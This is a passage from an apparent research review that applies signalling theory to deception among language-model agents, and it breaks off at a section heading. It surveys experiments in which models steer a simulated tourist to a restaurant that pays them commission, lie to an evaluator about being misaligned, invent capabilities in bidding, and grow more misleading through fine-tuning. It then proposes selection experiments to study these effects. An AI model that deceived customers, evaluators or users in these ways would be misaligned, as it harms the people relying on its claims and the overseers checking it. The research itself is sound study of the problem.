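In many experiments, a fixed language model plays the customer or the judge. A better receiver never replaces it, even when it accepts false claims, so the limit on those claims, $G/(G+L)$, has no effect. The senders evolve towards whatever persuades this model, including tricks that receivers would evolve to ignore if they could.

In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025), one model advised a tourist, played by another model, on where to eat. The adviser knew which of two restaurants the tourist would prefer, but the other paid the adviser a 20% commission. Nobody told the adviser to deceive. When the tourist fully trusted the adviser and both could see their past consultations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended the restaurant that paid the commission in 85% of trials. Across the models, 95% to 100% of such attempts to deceive succeeded.

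At those rates, the tourist would reach the better restaurant less than a fifth of the time. Tossing a coin would work better, so evolving tourists would stop listening.

Receivers can also change by learning, as some did in the repeated games. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma, about 90% of first-round announcements were false: the agents promised to order the cheap dish, then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish. They had ordered it in every round, so the false promises had never gained them anything.

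Llama 4 Maverick did not adapt in this way. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 per round, while the others averaged 2.37, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds. When the Llama agent announced last, after hearing everyone else, it earned only 0.23. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama, unlike the other models, treated announcements as commitments.

If operators replaced low-earning models with high-earning ones, this trust would soon disappear. But all-Llama groups earned 2.99 per agent, compared with 2.00 in all-GPT groups, so selection among whole groups would favour Llama.

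### A starting point no animal has

Language-model agents start with a human language, whereas the blue light that Floreano and colleagues' robots could emit had no meaning to them at first. The claim "I can do this job" already has a meaning, and receivers may believe it from the first round. A population of language-model agents therefore need not start in the silent state, from which it is hard for honest signalling to evolve.

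These agents also start out knowing about lying. Their pretraining text contains sales talk, bluffing and explanations of game theory, and later training discourages some of what they learned from it. In *Evolving Deception*, the bidding agents' deception rate was above 0.84 before they first revised their strategies.

Models differ in how honest they are to begin with. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested how often models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Among ten models from 2024 and early 2025, the rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). They infer that honesty depends on how developers design and fine-tune a model, not just on how capable it is.

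### Error or deception

A model that makes a false statement may be mistaken rather than lying. Ren and colleagues separate errors from lies by asking about the same fact in two ways. They first put the model under pressure, for example by having it write a text that would be more persuasive if it contained a falsehood. They then ask about the fact neutrally, several times, to find out what the model consistently answers. The model is mistaken if its neutral answer is false, and it has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts that answer.

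A lie in this sense need not harm anyone, so it is not always functional deception. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which lowered everyone's share of the bill. A count of broken announcements would rank these agents among the most deceptive in the experiment, although their false announcements did no obvious harm to the others.

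The direction of false statements is some evidence of whether agents in the hiring game are deceiving receivers or are merely confused about their abilities. If they were confused, some capable agents would say they were incapable, whereas nearly all deceptive statements would be claims to be capable. However, a model may also falsely claim to be capable because it is overconfident.

Changing what the sender can gain is a better test, because an error should not become rarer when it stops being useful.

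Private plans can also help show whether a model intended to break its announcement. When GPT-5.2 broke its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, its plan had already described the false announcement in 99.9% of cases. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, the plan did so in only 4.5% of such cases. GPT-5.2 apparently changed its choice after seeing the others' announcements. But the model also writes the plan, so the plan may not reveal what produced the action.

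### Do agents respond to payoffs?

Taylor and Bergen varied what the sender could gain. In each trial, a model chose between two options and then sent the other player a message in its own words. In the basic version, the other player chose last. They counted a message as deceptive if it stated the opposite of the model's choice. They never asked the model to deceive, and they mentioned deception only in the condition with the moral reminder.

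The basic game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The table combines the results for all eight models, with 1,152 trials per condition and 5,760 in total.

| Condition | False messages | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 217 | 19% |
| Matching Pennies, but the other player has already chosen | 50 | 4% |
| All payoffs are zero | 64 | 6% |
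| Stag Hunt, where both do best by cooperating | 172 | 15% |
| Matching Pennies with the moral reminder | 108 | 9% |

More than three quarters of the false messages disappeared when the message could no longer affect the other player's choice, so the models were responding to payoffs. The false messages that remained (4% to 6%) give a rough estimate of how many were due to error or habit.

The Stag Hunt result fits the theory less well. In 164 of the 172 false messages, the model reported choosing the cooperative option when it had chosen the safe one. This is too one-sided to be random error. But in the standard Stag Hunt, the safe option gives the same payoff whatever the other player does, so a player who has chosen it gains nothing by misleading a partner. The models may just tend to sound cooperative.

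Taylor and Bergen also point out that the models' training data probably includes games of this kind and the recommended strategies. A model may therefore respond to payoffs because it recognises the game, and respond less well when it doesn't.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games and found that the models broke 56.6% of their promises. Models broke promises 72.9% of the time when doing so would benefit them without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would benefit them but harm the group. Selection among unrelated agents would not favour breaking fewer promises when the group would be harmed. But the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so differences between the games may explain the gap.

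The researchers also assigned the promises, so the models had not chosen to make them. A model that ignored its promise and always ordered the expensive dish would count as a liar whenever it had been assigned a promise to order the cheap one. Most models did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise, which one would expect if they were ignoring it.

In Pham's second game, the prompt told a model that it was misaligned, and another model then evaluated it. The evaluated model could confess or deceive the evaluator. All four models tested chose deception in every trial, whether or not the prompt told them to deceive. This shows that they would deceive, but because the rate never varied, the result cannot show whether they were responding to the payoffs or playing the role that the prompt suggested.

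Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, found that permission to lie clearly increased false declarations, even though the game's rules and payoffs stayed the same. Twenty agents based on GPT-5 mini shared a limited natural resource, built up industry and armies, and could attack their neighbours. Each turn they declared whom they would attack next, if anyone. Across about 18,700 declarations, 44% were false when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% were false when it gave permission to lie.

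Not all of these false declarations were deceptive. The researchers counted any declaration that didn't match the agent's next action as a lie, even if the agent had called off an attack because its target had grown stronger. Agents rarely promised peace and then attacked (0.4% to 2% of declarations). Most lies were threats that agents didn't carry out or attacks on a target other than the one declared. Still, changes of plan don't obviously explain why permission raised the rate by 21 percentage points.

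### More false reports among agents with the same goal

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, reports the result that fits the theory least well. If common interest makes signals reliable, agents with the same goal should deceive each other less than competitors do. But in this experiment, 28.65% of messages were deceptive among agents with aligned goals, compared with 21.65% among competitive agents and 19.31% in mixed groups.

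In *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), four GPT-5.4 agents explored four regions, gathered food and water, and could send each other reports. A shared settlement used up one unit of each resource per round. Each agent's goal was to keep the settlement alive in the aligned condition and to end with the most resources in the competitive condition. Each condition had 50 trials of ten rounds.

Competitive agents sent fewer than half as many messages as aligned agents. The gap was wider when counted per agent and round rather than per message, with 23.25% for aligned agents and 7.95% for competitive ones.

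However, many of the aligned agents' false reports look like errors. Their private plans usually showed no intention to mislead, and they apparently filled gaps in their knowledge with plausible guesses. Unplanned deception occurred in 20.10% of their rounds and planned deception in 4.75%. Among competitive agents the pattern was reversed, with unplanned deception in 6.15% of rounds and planned deception in 24.65%.

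The experiment scored a report as fabricated if the sender had not observed its content itself, so an agent that passed on a teammate's true report could count as deceptive. The experiment therefore did not measure how well messages predicted the true state of the world.

Competitive agents sent no deceptive message in 92.9% of the rounds in which they planned to deceive. Instead, they withheld what they knew. The theory predicts this behaviour for competitors, and Mitri and colleagues' genetically unrelated robots evolved to do the same.

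The aligned agents' false reports are still a practical problem, and selection might not remove them. All 50 aligned settlements survived, so an operator who chose which teams to copy by whether their settlements survived would not have favored the more accurate teams.

### What tests without selection can refute

None of these experiments copied successful agents. Bhandary and colleagues note as a limitation that their prompts never changed within or between simulations. The results describe populations before selection, so they cannot test the theory's predictions about how selection will change them. They are partial evidence against the premise that behaviour follows payoffs, because permission to lie and moral reminders changed behaviour while the payoffs stayed the same.

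The starting population still affects the outcome, but if lying carries no penalty and receivers go on believing claims, honesty training only delays the spread of lies. With selection as strong as in the earlier example, the share of liars among incapable senders would grow from one in a thousand to half in about 12 generations. Starting from one in a million, it would take about 23. Making lying a thousand times rarer at the start would therefore delay its spread by only 11 or 12 generations.

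Where full honesty is stable, the starting mix of strategies can permanently affect the outcome. With $c_H = 0.9$ and $c_L = 1.2$, agents in the hiring market stopped making claims when the population started from an even mix. Suppose instead that training produces a population in which all capable agents claim to be capable, 10% of incapable ones lie, and receivers accept 95% of claims. Capable agents then earn 0.05 by claiming, liars lose 0.25, and receivers gain by trusting, so the population becomes fully honest.

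Tendencies in a model's weights can also limit which behaviours selection among prompts can produce. If no prompt could make a model lie, a population of its copies would stay honest even where lying would increase an agent's fitness.

One could use the starting population to explain away any result that contradicts the theory. An experimenter can prevent this by starting identical populations under different payoffs. Suppose half of the incapable agents lie at first. Lying should decline if each lie lowers the liar's payoff by 1.2, and spread if lying carries no penalty and receivers still accept some claims. If lying changed in the same way under both payoffs in repeated runs, the cause would probably be the agents' training or the way their prompts were rewritten.

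## Experiments that put language-model agents under selection

Four experiments have selected for successful behaviour in language models. In *Evolving Deception*, agents competed for contracts and then rewrote their own instructions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned models on the messages that simulated audiences preferred. Both experiments counted false statements. Vallinder and Hughes (2024, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*) and Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*) followed populations over many generations, but their agents sent no messages, so these two experiments measured cooperation rather than deception.

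| Experiment | What carries over | What counts as success | Receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evolving Deception* | An agent's rewritten prompt | Winning a contract | A fixed client that cannot check claims |
| El and Zou | A model's weights | Votes of 20 simulated people | A fixed audience that cannot check claims |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies of the six richest agents | Resources after 12 rounds | None, since nobody sends messages |
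| Willis and colleagues | A user's choice of model and attitude | Payoff compared with a random peer's | None, since nobody sends messages |

### The Bidding Arena

*Evolving Deception* uses 50 scenarios, each with a client's request and private profiles of what two bidders can really do. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior one needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both limits, so each could gain by lying.

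GPT-4o played the client, which picked a winner from the bidders' statements alone. A separate GPT-4o auditor compared the statements with the private profiles and counted falsehoods, but did not affect the outcome. After a five-turn session, the first bidder reflected on the result and rewrote its prompt. The table shows the results for six models when their prompts did not mention deception.

| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Deceptive turns before | Deceptive turns after |
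|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Grok-4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Both measures rose for every model. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood was at least 84% before revision and ended between 90% and 98%.

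The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The "before" figures come from auctions in which each bidder made a single proposal, and neither bidder won more than 12% of the time, although the client was told to pick one of them. In debates over several turns, the two bidders' win rates add up to 100%, and GPT-5 won 16% to 18% as first bidder without any revision. Against that baseline, revision nearly tripled its win rate instead of multiplying it by eight, while its share of deceptive turns roughly doubled.

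The deception figures are also inconsistent if each bidder speaks only once, because the share of deceptive turns should then equal the share of deceptive sessions. For GPT-5, the reported shares are 0.64 of turns and 0.94 of sessions.

### Is the deception evolutionarily stable?

*Evolving Deception* calls deception "an evolutionarily stable strategy", but its experiment did not test this. Each agent revised its prompt once, and no agent left copies, so there was no population for a rare alternative to invade. A test would compare the win rates of honest and deceptive bidders, first with a few honest bidders among deceptive ones, then with a few deceptive bidders among honest ones.

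Lying may well be stable among the bidders alone. Suppose the client always hires whoever makes the more attractive offer, and chooses at random if the offers are equal. In a population of liars, each bidder wins half of its auctions and a rare honest bidder wins fewer, while a rare liar in an honest population wins more than half. This is much like the hiring game in which claims are free and receivers never stop believing them, so signalling theory predicts the result.

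But the whole market is stable only if the client's strategy is also a best reply. Once most bidders lied, a client that suffered from late or overpriced work would do better to demand evidence or hire nobody. The GPT-4o client lost nothing from bad work, could not check the bidders' claims and never changed its strategy. People might have made the same choices, since human experts who read 50 of the sessions agreed with the client 96% of the time, but they also judged only the statements and never saw the work delivered. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about markets where receivers adapt.

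The researchers also steered some agents towards honesty or deception in ten scenarios where bidders had permission to deceive. The honesty prompt told agents not to lie because "being caught will ruin your reputation", although nothing in the arena could catch them. Gemini won every auction with this prompt. Among agents steered towards deception, the highest win rate the study highlights is Kimi's 90%.

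The honesty-guided agents were not honest, so this result does not show whether a truthful bidder could win. With honesty guidance, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that reflected without steering. These claims were confined to about 40% of their turns. *Evolving Deception* interprets the high count as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

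The same problem affects the study's conclusion that deception transfers better to new tasks. Agents revised their strategies in one scenario and then competed in nine others. Deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won every time, while honesty-guided Qwen won 67% of the time and unrevised agents won 11% to 22%. These figures compare two instructions, and agents given either one may have lied.

### Training on what audiences prefer

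El and Zou applied selection to a model's messages and used fine-tuning to carry the result into its weights. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the winning pitches. They did the same with campaign statements and with social media posts about news stories. In all three tasks, they instructed the models to stay truthful.

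GPT-4o measured deception by comparing new messages with the original product descriptions, biographies or articles. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the description did not mention the material. The gain in the table is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | False messages before | False messages after |
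|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Llama | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.16 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% |

False messages became more common in five of the six cases, but in most cases they remained rare. Qwen's 57% increase in sales misrepresentation is a rise from nine pitches in 1,024 to about 15. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, which measures the noise in the check but not how much the result would vary if they retrained the models.

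The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% gain came from the method shown in the table, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from a variant that also trained models to predict customers' comments.

Falsehoods cannot explain most of the rise in win rates in sales. Llama's share of false pitches rose by 0.13 percentage points, so even if every extra false pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, this would account for only 0.13 of the 6.26 points that Llama gained. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more, yet its win rate hardly changed. The extra falsehoods in sales were therefore probably a by-product of some other change in the writing, much as accuracy fell in Pilgrim and colleagues' market because agents saved tokens. Falsehoods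 could have mattered more on social media, where Qwen's rate of falsehoods rose by 2.31 points and its win rate by 5.44.

A simple selection model gives another check. Let $\varphi$ be the share of messages that are false, and $w$ the probability that a false message beats a true one. If the model writes two messages and the researchers keep the winner, the share of false messages among those kept is

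$$\varphi' = \varphi^2 + 2\varphi(1-\varphi)\,w.$$

When false messages are rare, this is about $2w\varphi$. Their share stays the same if they win half the time and doubles if they always win. Qwen's false posts on social media became 2.4 times as common, which is more than one round of choosing between two posts can produce. The three checks gave values from 3.2% to 5.0%, so the excess may be noise. If it is real, fine-tuning must have strengthened some broader habit, such as adding vivid details. Selection on weights can do this because it also changes behaviour beyond the messages that won.

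A direct test would compare true and false pitches by the same model for the same product. If false pitches won more often, they would be deceptive in the functional sense.

As in the Bidding Arena, the simulated audience could not check anything and never learned. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, the people preferred the trained Llama model's in 56.2% of 925 choices, but they could not check the claims either. El and Zou suggest that real users might use outside knowledge to penalise fabrications. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated people. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by an average of 18%, but election disinformation did not change on average.

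### Evolving generosity in a game without messages

Vallinder and Hughes came closer to biological selection. Their Donor Game starts with 12 agents with 10 units each. In every round, half of them decide how much to give to a partner, who receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, but a donor can see what its partner last gave and what that partner's earlier partners gave, up to three steps back.

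Vallinder and Hughes ran a donation game among language-model agents for ten generations, five times with each of three models. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents in each generation survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote strategies of their own. Donations grew across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell in all five runs with GPT-4o, and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

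Cooperation grew in three of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in those runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Cooperation seems to grow only when initial giving is above some threshold, but five runs are too few to locate it.

Selection may not be the main reason the models differed. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Donations could therefore rise or fall even if generosity did not affect survival. Vallinder and Hughes note that testing for this bias would require comparing new strategies against a fixed population.

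Cooperation depended on reputation. When donors could see only their partner's last donation, cooperation grew less with Claude and disappeared with Gemini. Letting agents spend resources to punish others helped Claude's populations, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer.

None of this tests whether selection favours deception, because the experimenters supplied an accurate record of every donation, so agents could not hide their selfishness. Vallinder and Hughes suggest letting recipients review their donors instead. Agents could then lie about each other, and this design would also test how reliable reputations remain.

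### Large populations and group size

Willis and colleagues asked three models to write strategies for games in which individual and group interests conflict. Half of the prompts asked for a "collective" attitude and half for a "selfish" one. The models turned their strategies into code, so simulating 512 users for 2,000 generations took little computation.

In each generation, a user compared its payoff $\pi_i$ with that of a random peer, $\pi_j$, and copied the peer's model and attitude with probability

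$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_j-\pi_i)}}.$$

Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, so the probability of copying a peer was always between 27% and 73%, even when the peer's payoff was much lower. A user who copied a peer drew a new strategy of the same type as the peer's, because people may know which assistant a friend uses without knowing its exact strategy.

The researchers repeated each simulation 100 times. The table gives the share of users with a collective attitude at the end, and the welfare they achieved on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

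| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster if at least half contribute | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups, since small groups are more likely to consist entirely of collective users by chance. But group size also changed the payoffs. The shared-fund game doubles each contribution of 1 and divides it equally among the group. A contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing almost doubles, from 0.5 to 0.97.

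Random grouping alone also can't make contributing worthwhile, because an agent in a group of four loses 0.5 by contributing, whatever the others do in that round. But the game lasted 20 rounds, and many strategies responded to earlier rounds. Collective agents could keep contributing while others did and stop when too many didn't. In a group of 64, one agent's choice has much less influence on what the rest do next.

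The agents were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated. The simulated users always reported their payoffs truthfully to their peers. Like the Donor Game, the simulation does not include the behaviour that signalling theory is about.

### Markets where lying has a price

Some 2026 market experiments vary the consequences of lying, although the agents adapt through memory or reflection instead of selection. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), ten GPT-4o sellers traded with ten GPT-4o buyers for ten rounds. A seller earned 4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and 6 by selling a low-quality one as high-quality, which left the buyer 4 worse off. Buyers discovered the true quality after the purchase and rated the seller.

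In a second version of the market, sellers could also back a claim with a deposit of 8. A buyer could challenge the claim for a fee of 1 and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability $p$, lying earns $6-8p$, which is less than the 4 earned by honesty when $p$ exceeds $1/4$. A deceived buyer gains 7 by challenging, so it should always do so. Because buyers learn the truth at no extra cost, checking does not die out when lies become rare, whereas it can in the inspection game.

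The average number of false sales per run fell from 45.8 to 14.0 when deposits were available, or from about 13% of all sales to 3%. The theory predicts a fall, but the payoffs don't fully explain it. Deposits were voluntary, and buyers bought everything on offer with or without one, so a seller could have earned the most by lying without a deposit. Ratings did not affect sales either, so in both markets a profit-maximising seller would have lied every time. If an operator copied the richest sellers and buyers kept buying everything, lying should spread despite the deposits.

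Another result from the same markets supports this caution. When Lei and colleagues let sellers exchange messages and put them under financial pressure, false sales in the market without deposits fell to between 7.4 and 9.8 per run. This was a larger drop than deposits had produced, even though lying remained the most profitable option.

When the researchers probed the agents' intentions in the market without deposits, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. Theory predicts both temptations, but these figures measure the sellers' plans rather than how often they lied.

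In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, buyers learn the truth about each purchase. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a platform that receives only complaints, some of them mistaken. Under competitive pressure, its merchants invented product features in 63% to 80% of their listings, even when told to be honest.

A fixed penalty per complaint would also hurt honest merchants. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise only complaints above a threshold $\tau$, set near the rate that honest merchants receive by mistake. If $r$ is a merchant's reputation from 0 to 1 and $D$ its complaint rate, it loses

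$$c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\,D-\tau)$$

from its reputation, where $c$ sets the overall severity. The term $\lambda r$ makes penalties harsher for trusted merchants, on the assumption that buyers scrutinise their claims less. With the study's value of $\lambda \approx 3.6$, the same excess of complaints costs a top-rated merchant 4.6 times as much reputation as one with a reputation of zero.

Merchants whose reputation fell received a short note asking them to reconsider what might have reduced their sales. They then invented far fewer features, while merchants whose reputation stayed high regardless of what they wrote kept inventing them. A placebo note sent at the same time did not have the same effect. This supports the prediction that lying depends on what the liar loses. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt was not enough to produce the same self-correction, but selection would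 not require agents to understand the rule.

### When receivers respond

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, studied a used-car market in which one dishonest operator controls several of the 12 sellers and uses them to advertise poor cars as good ones. When the reputation of one of these sellers falls below 0.3, the operator replaces it at no charge with a new identity whose reputation starts at 0.8.

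Buyers saw sellers' reputations and remembered their own last ten purchases. As the number of dishonest sellers rose from three to nine, bids fell from about ten per round to six. The nine dishonest sellers were three quarters of all sellers but took only 10% to 17% of revenue. Buyers became more cautious as deception became more common, as frequency dependence predicts, even though their weights did not change.

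Karten and colleagues also trained a buyer, a small Qwen model, with reinforcement learning. During training, its detection rate for dishonest sellers rose slightly, from 88% to 92%, even as the number of such sellers increased from three to about seven. It still rejected most honest offers, accepting only 17% to 33% of them. The sellers' model stayed fixed while the buyer learned, the reverse of the Bidding Arena, where the sender adapted to a fixed receiver. Karten and colleagues note that markets with continuously adapting agents remain untested.

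Receivers can also respond to deception during repeated play. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) gave agents different personas and measured how much their messages revealed about their next action. Messages from benevolent and neutral agents carried about 0.5 bits, where 1 bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Deceptive agents' messages carried 0.02 bits, and these agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. Their partners stopped trusting them, and both sides ended up defecting for low payoffs. If an operator copied the agents with the highest payoffs, pairs that kept their promises might leave more copies than the deceivers.

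Selection on receivers could still fail to maintain careful checking. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) uses an evolutionary model with deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators, which are honest but lower their own payoff by verifying what others say. When an investigator meets a truth-teller, only the investigator loses payoff. Checking can therefore decline when deceivers are rare, as in the inspection game.

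## Which parameters to vary, and what each prediction expects

The selection and training experiments on language models changed only the senders, changed only the receivers, or left out messages. An experiment based on the hiring game could let senders and receivers evolve together while the operator sets every payoff.

Senders and receivers would form two populations, whose members differ only in their system prompts. In each round, the operator picks 40% of the senders at random and gives them a tool that the job requires, so a prompt's copies don't inherit its capability. Every sender then claims to be capable or stays silent. The operator deducts $c_H$ or $c_L$ from those that claim, and a receiver hires or refuses each of them. After several rounds, prompts that earned more get more copies, and a separate model, which is not shown the rules or the results, rewords some of the copies.

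The operator knows who has the tool, so no auditor has to judge which claims are false. At first, senders should choose between two fixed messages instead of writing freely, because some lies in free text would be more convincing than others.

### Nine parameters, the most decisive first

Signalling theory has three simpler rivals. According to the handicap principle, claims are honest because honest senders give something up to make them. *Evolving Deception* suggests that competition leads agents to deceive, and says little about how receivers respond. One could also argue that a model's training determines how much it lies and that payoffs hardly matter. The table lists the parameters in order of how well they separate signalling theory from these rivals. Unless otherwise noted, agents are unrelated and nobody checks claims.

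| Parameter | Predicted effect | Threshold in the hiring game | Section with the derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price charged equally to all who claim | Never produces full honesty | Claims disappear above $V = 1$ | The price of signalling and the cost of lying |
| Frozen or adapting receivers | If lying pays, frozen trusting receivers let it spread to all incapable senders, while adapting ones limit it | Trusting stops paying when a third of claims are false, $G/(G+L)$ | Mimicry and the advantage of being a rare deceiver |
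| Receivers' stakes $G$ and $L$ | With adapting receivers and $c_H < c_L < V$, doubling $L$ halves lying | $\alpha = pG/((1-p)L)$, or 1/3 | Why partial honesty is the likeliest outcome |
| Relatedness and level of selection | Relatedness or selection on team earnings suppresses lies within a team; replacement from within the team removes the effect of relatedness | $r = (V-c_L)/L$, or 0.5 for free claims | Shared interests, relatedness and the level of selection |
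| Checking cost $k$ and fine $F$ | If receivers choose how often to check, a lower $k$ reduces lying but a higher $F$ only reduces checking | False share of claims $k/L$; for checks at a fixed rate, $q = V/(V+F)$ | Verification, punishment and reputation |
| Share $p$ of capable senders | With adapting receivers and $c_H < c_L < V$, a higher $p$ makes incapable senders lie more | All of them lie above $p = L/(G+L)$, or 2/3 | Follows from the formula for $\alpha$ |
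| Cost of lying $c_L$ | Below the threshold, raising it increases trust but not long-run honesty; above it, full honesty is stable | $c_L = V = 1$ | Why partial honesty is the likeliest outcome |
| Repeated partners | Lying falls as the liar has more future work to lose | More than 2.5 further rounds if every lie comes to light | Verification, punishment and reputation |
| Starting share of liars | No lasting effect when $c_H = 0$ and $c_L > 0$ | At $c_H = 0.9$, capable senders need 90% acceptance | Why partial honesty is the likeliest outcome |

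The equal price comes first because the handicap principle and signalling theory make opposite predictions about it. Freezing the receivers tests whether competition among senders alone can explain the outcome. If it can, letting the receivers adapt should make little difference.

The stakes rank high because $G$ and $L" apply to the receiver. A liar's payoffs are the same at $L = 2$ and $L = 4$, so an account based only on senders' gains predicts no change. Fines are a similar test, because one might expect a heavier fine to reduce lying permanently. Varying relatedness distinguishes the effects of selection from those of agents' own reflection, because an agent that thinks only about its own earnings has no reason to avoid deceiving a clone.

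Less obviously, incapable senders should lie more often as $p$ rises. When more senders are capable, claims are more often true, so receivers can tolerate more liars. At $p = 0.2$, one in eight incapable senders should lie; at 0.4, one in three; and at 0.6, three in four. In all three cases a third of *claims* are false, so an experimenter who measured only the share of claims that are false would see no effect. Once $p$ passes two thirds, hiring everyone is profitable, and trust never declines.

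Varying $c_L$ alone with frozen receivers is a weak test, because nearly every account predicts less lying when lying costs more. Varying whether partners meet repeatedly is weak for the same reason. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* shows that repeated interaction can support low-cost signals even where sender and receiver have no interest in coordinating, but ordinary prudence would produce the same result. Familiarity should be varied separately from the number of meetings, as Siberian jays illustrate. Neighbours meet repeatedly, yet the breeding jays that Cunha and Griesser tested responded less to neighbours' warnings than to those of former group members.

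### The core design

The core experiment tests each of two costs of lying with each of two kinds of receiver. Honest claims have no cost in any condition ($c_H = 0$). Frozen receivers accept every claim, while adapting receivers evolve alongside the senders.

| Receivers | $c_L$ | Incapable senders that lie | Claims accepted | Claims that are false | Successful lies per 1,000 senders | Receiver's payoff per sender |
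|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, trusting | 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 600 | −0.8 |
| Frozen, trusting | 1.2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | +0.4 |
| Adapting | 0.3 | about 33% | about 30% | about 33% | 60 | 0 |
| Adapting | 1.2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | +0.4 |

At $c_L = 1.2$ the two kinds of receiver lead to the same outcome. At $c_L = 0.3$, adaptation cuts the number of successful lies by 90%. About two thirds of incapable senders stop lying, and most of the remaining lies fail.

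Testing a third value, $c_L = 0.6$, would make the design more informative. If receivers adapt, the acceptance rate should double to 60% while the lying rate stays near a third. Few other accounts predict that a cost imposed on liars will change how receivers behave but not how often liars lie.

Mutation keeps a population from reaching the zeros and hundreds in the table. If receivers are frozen, selection is as strong as in the earlier examples, and 1% of copies switch strategy in each direction, about 97% of incapable senders should lie at $c_L = 0.3$ and about 8% at $c_L = 1.2$. The 8% is further from its limit because a liar gains 0.7 at $c_L = 0.3$ but loses only 0.2 at $c_L = 1.2$, where selection therefore removes new liars slowly.

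The speed of change differs for the same reason. Without mutation, lying at $c_L = 0.3$ would rise from 10% to 90% of incapable senders in about 10 generations. At $c_L = 1.2$, it would take about 37 generations to fall from 90% to 10%. If the experiment stopped after 25 generations, roughly 31% of incapable senders would still be lying, and the experimenter might conclude that the penalty had only partly worked. Raising $c_L$ to 1.7 would make lying decline as fast as it spreads at 0.3.

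If receivers adapt and $c_L = 0.3$, lying and trust may rise and fall in cycles. But Huttegger and Zollman found in *The Robustness of Hybrid Equilibria in Costly Signaling Games* (2016) that mutation can stabilise a resting point near the hybrid equilibrium. Chisausky and colleagues suggest that the swings in their simulations could help biologists detect hybrid equilibria in nature.

In the hiring game, trust should peak first and lying about a quarter of a cycle later, or eight to nine generations later in a small cycle. This order helps distinguish a cycle from random drift, which would also produce swings but not in a consistent order.

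### Arms that charge everyone the same

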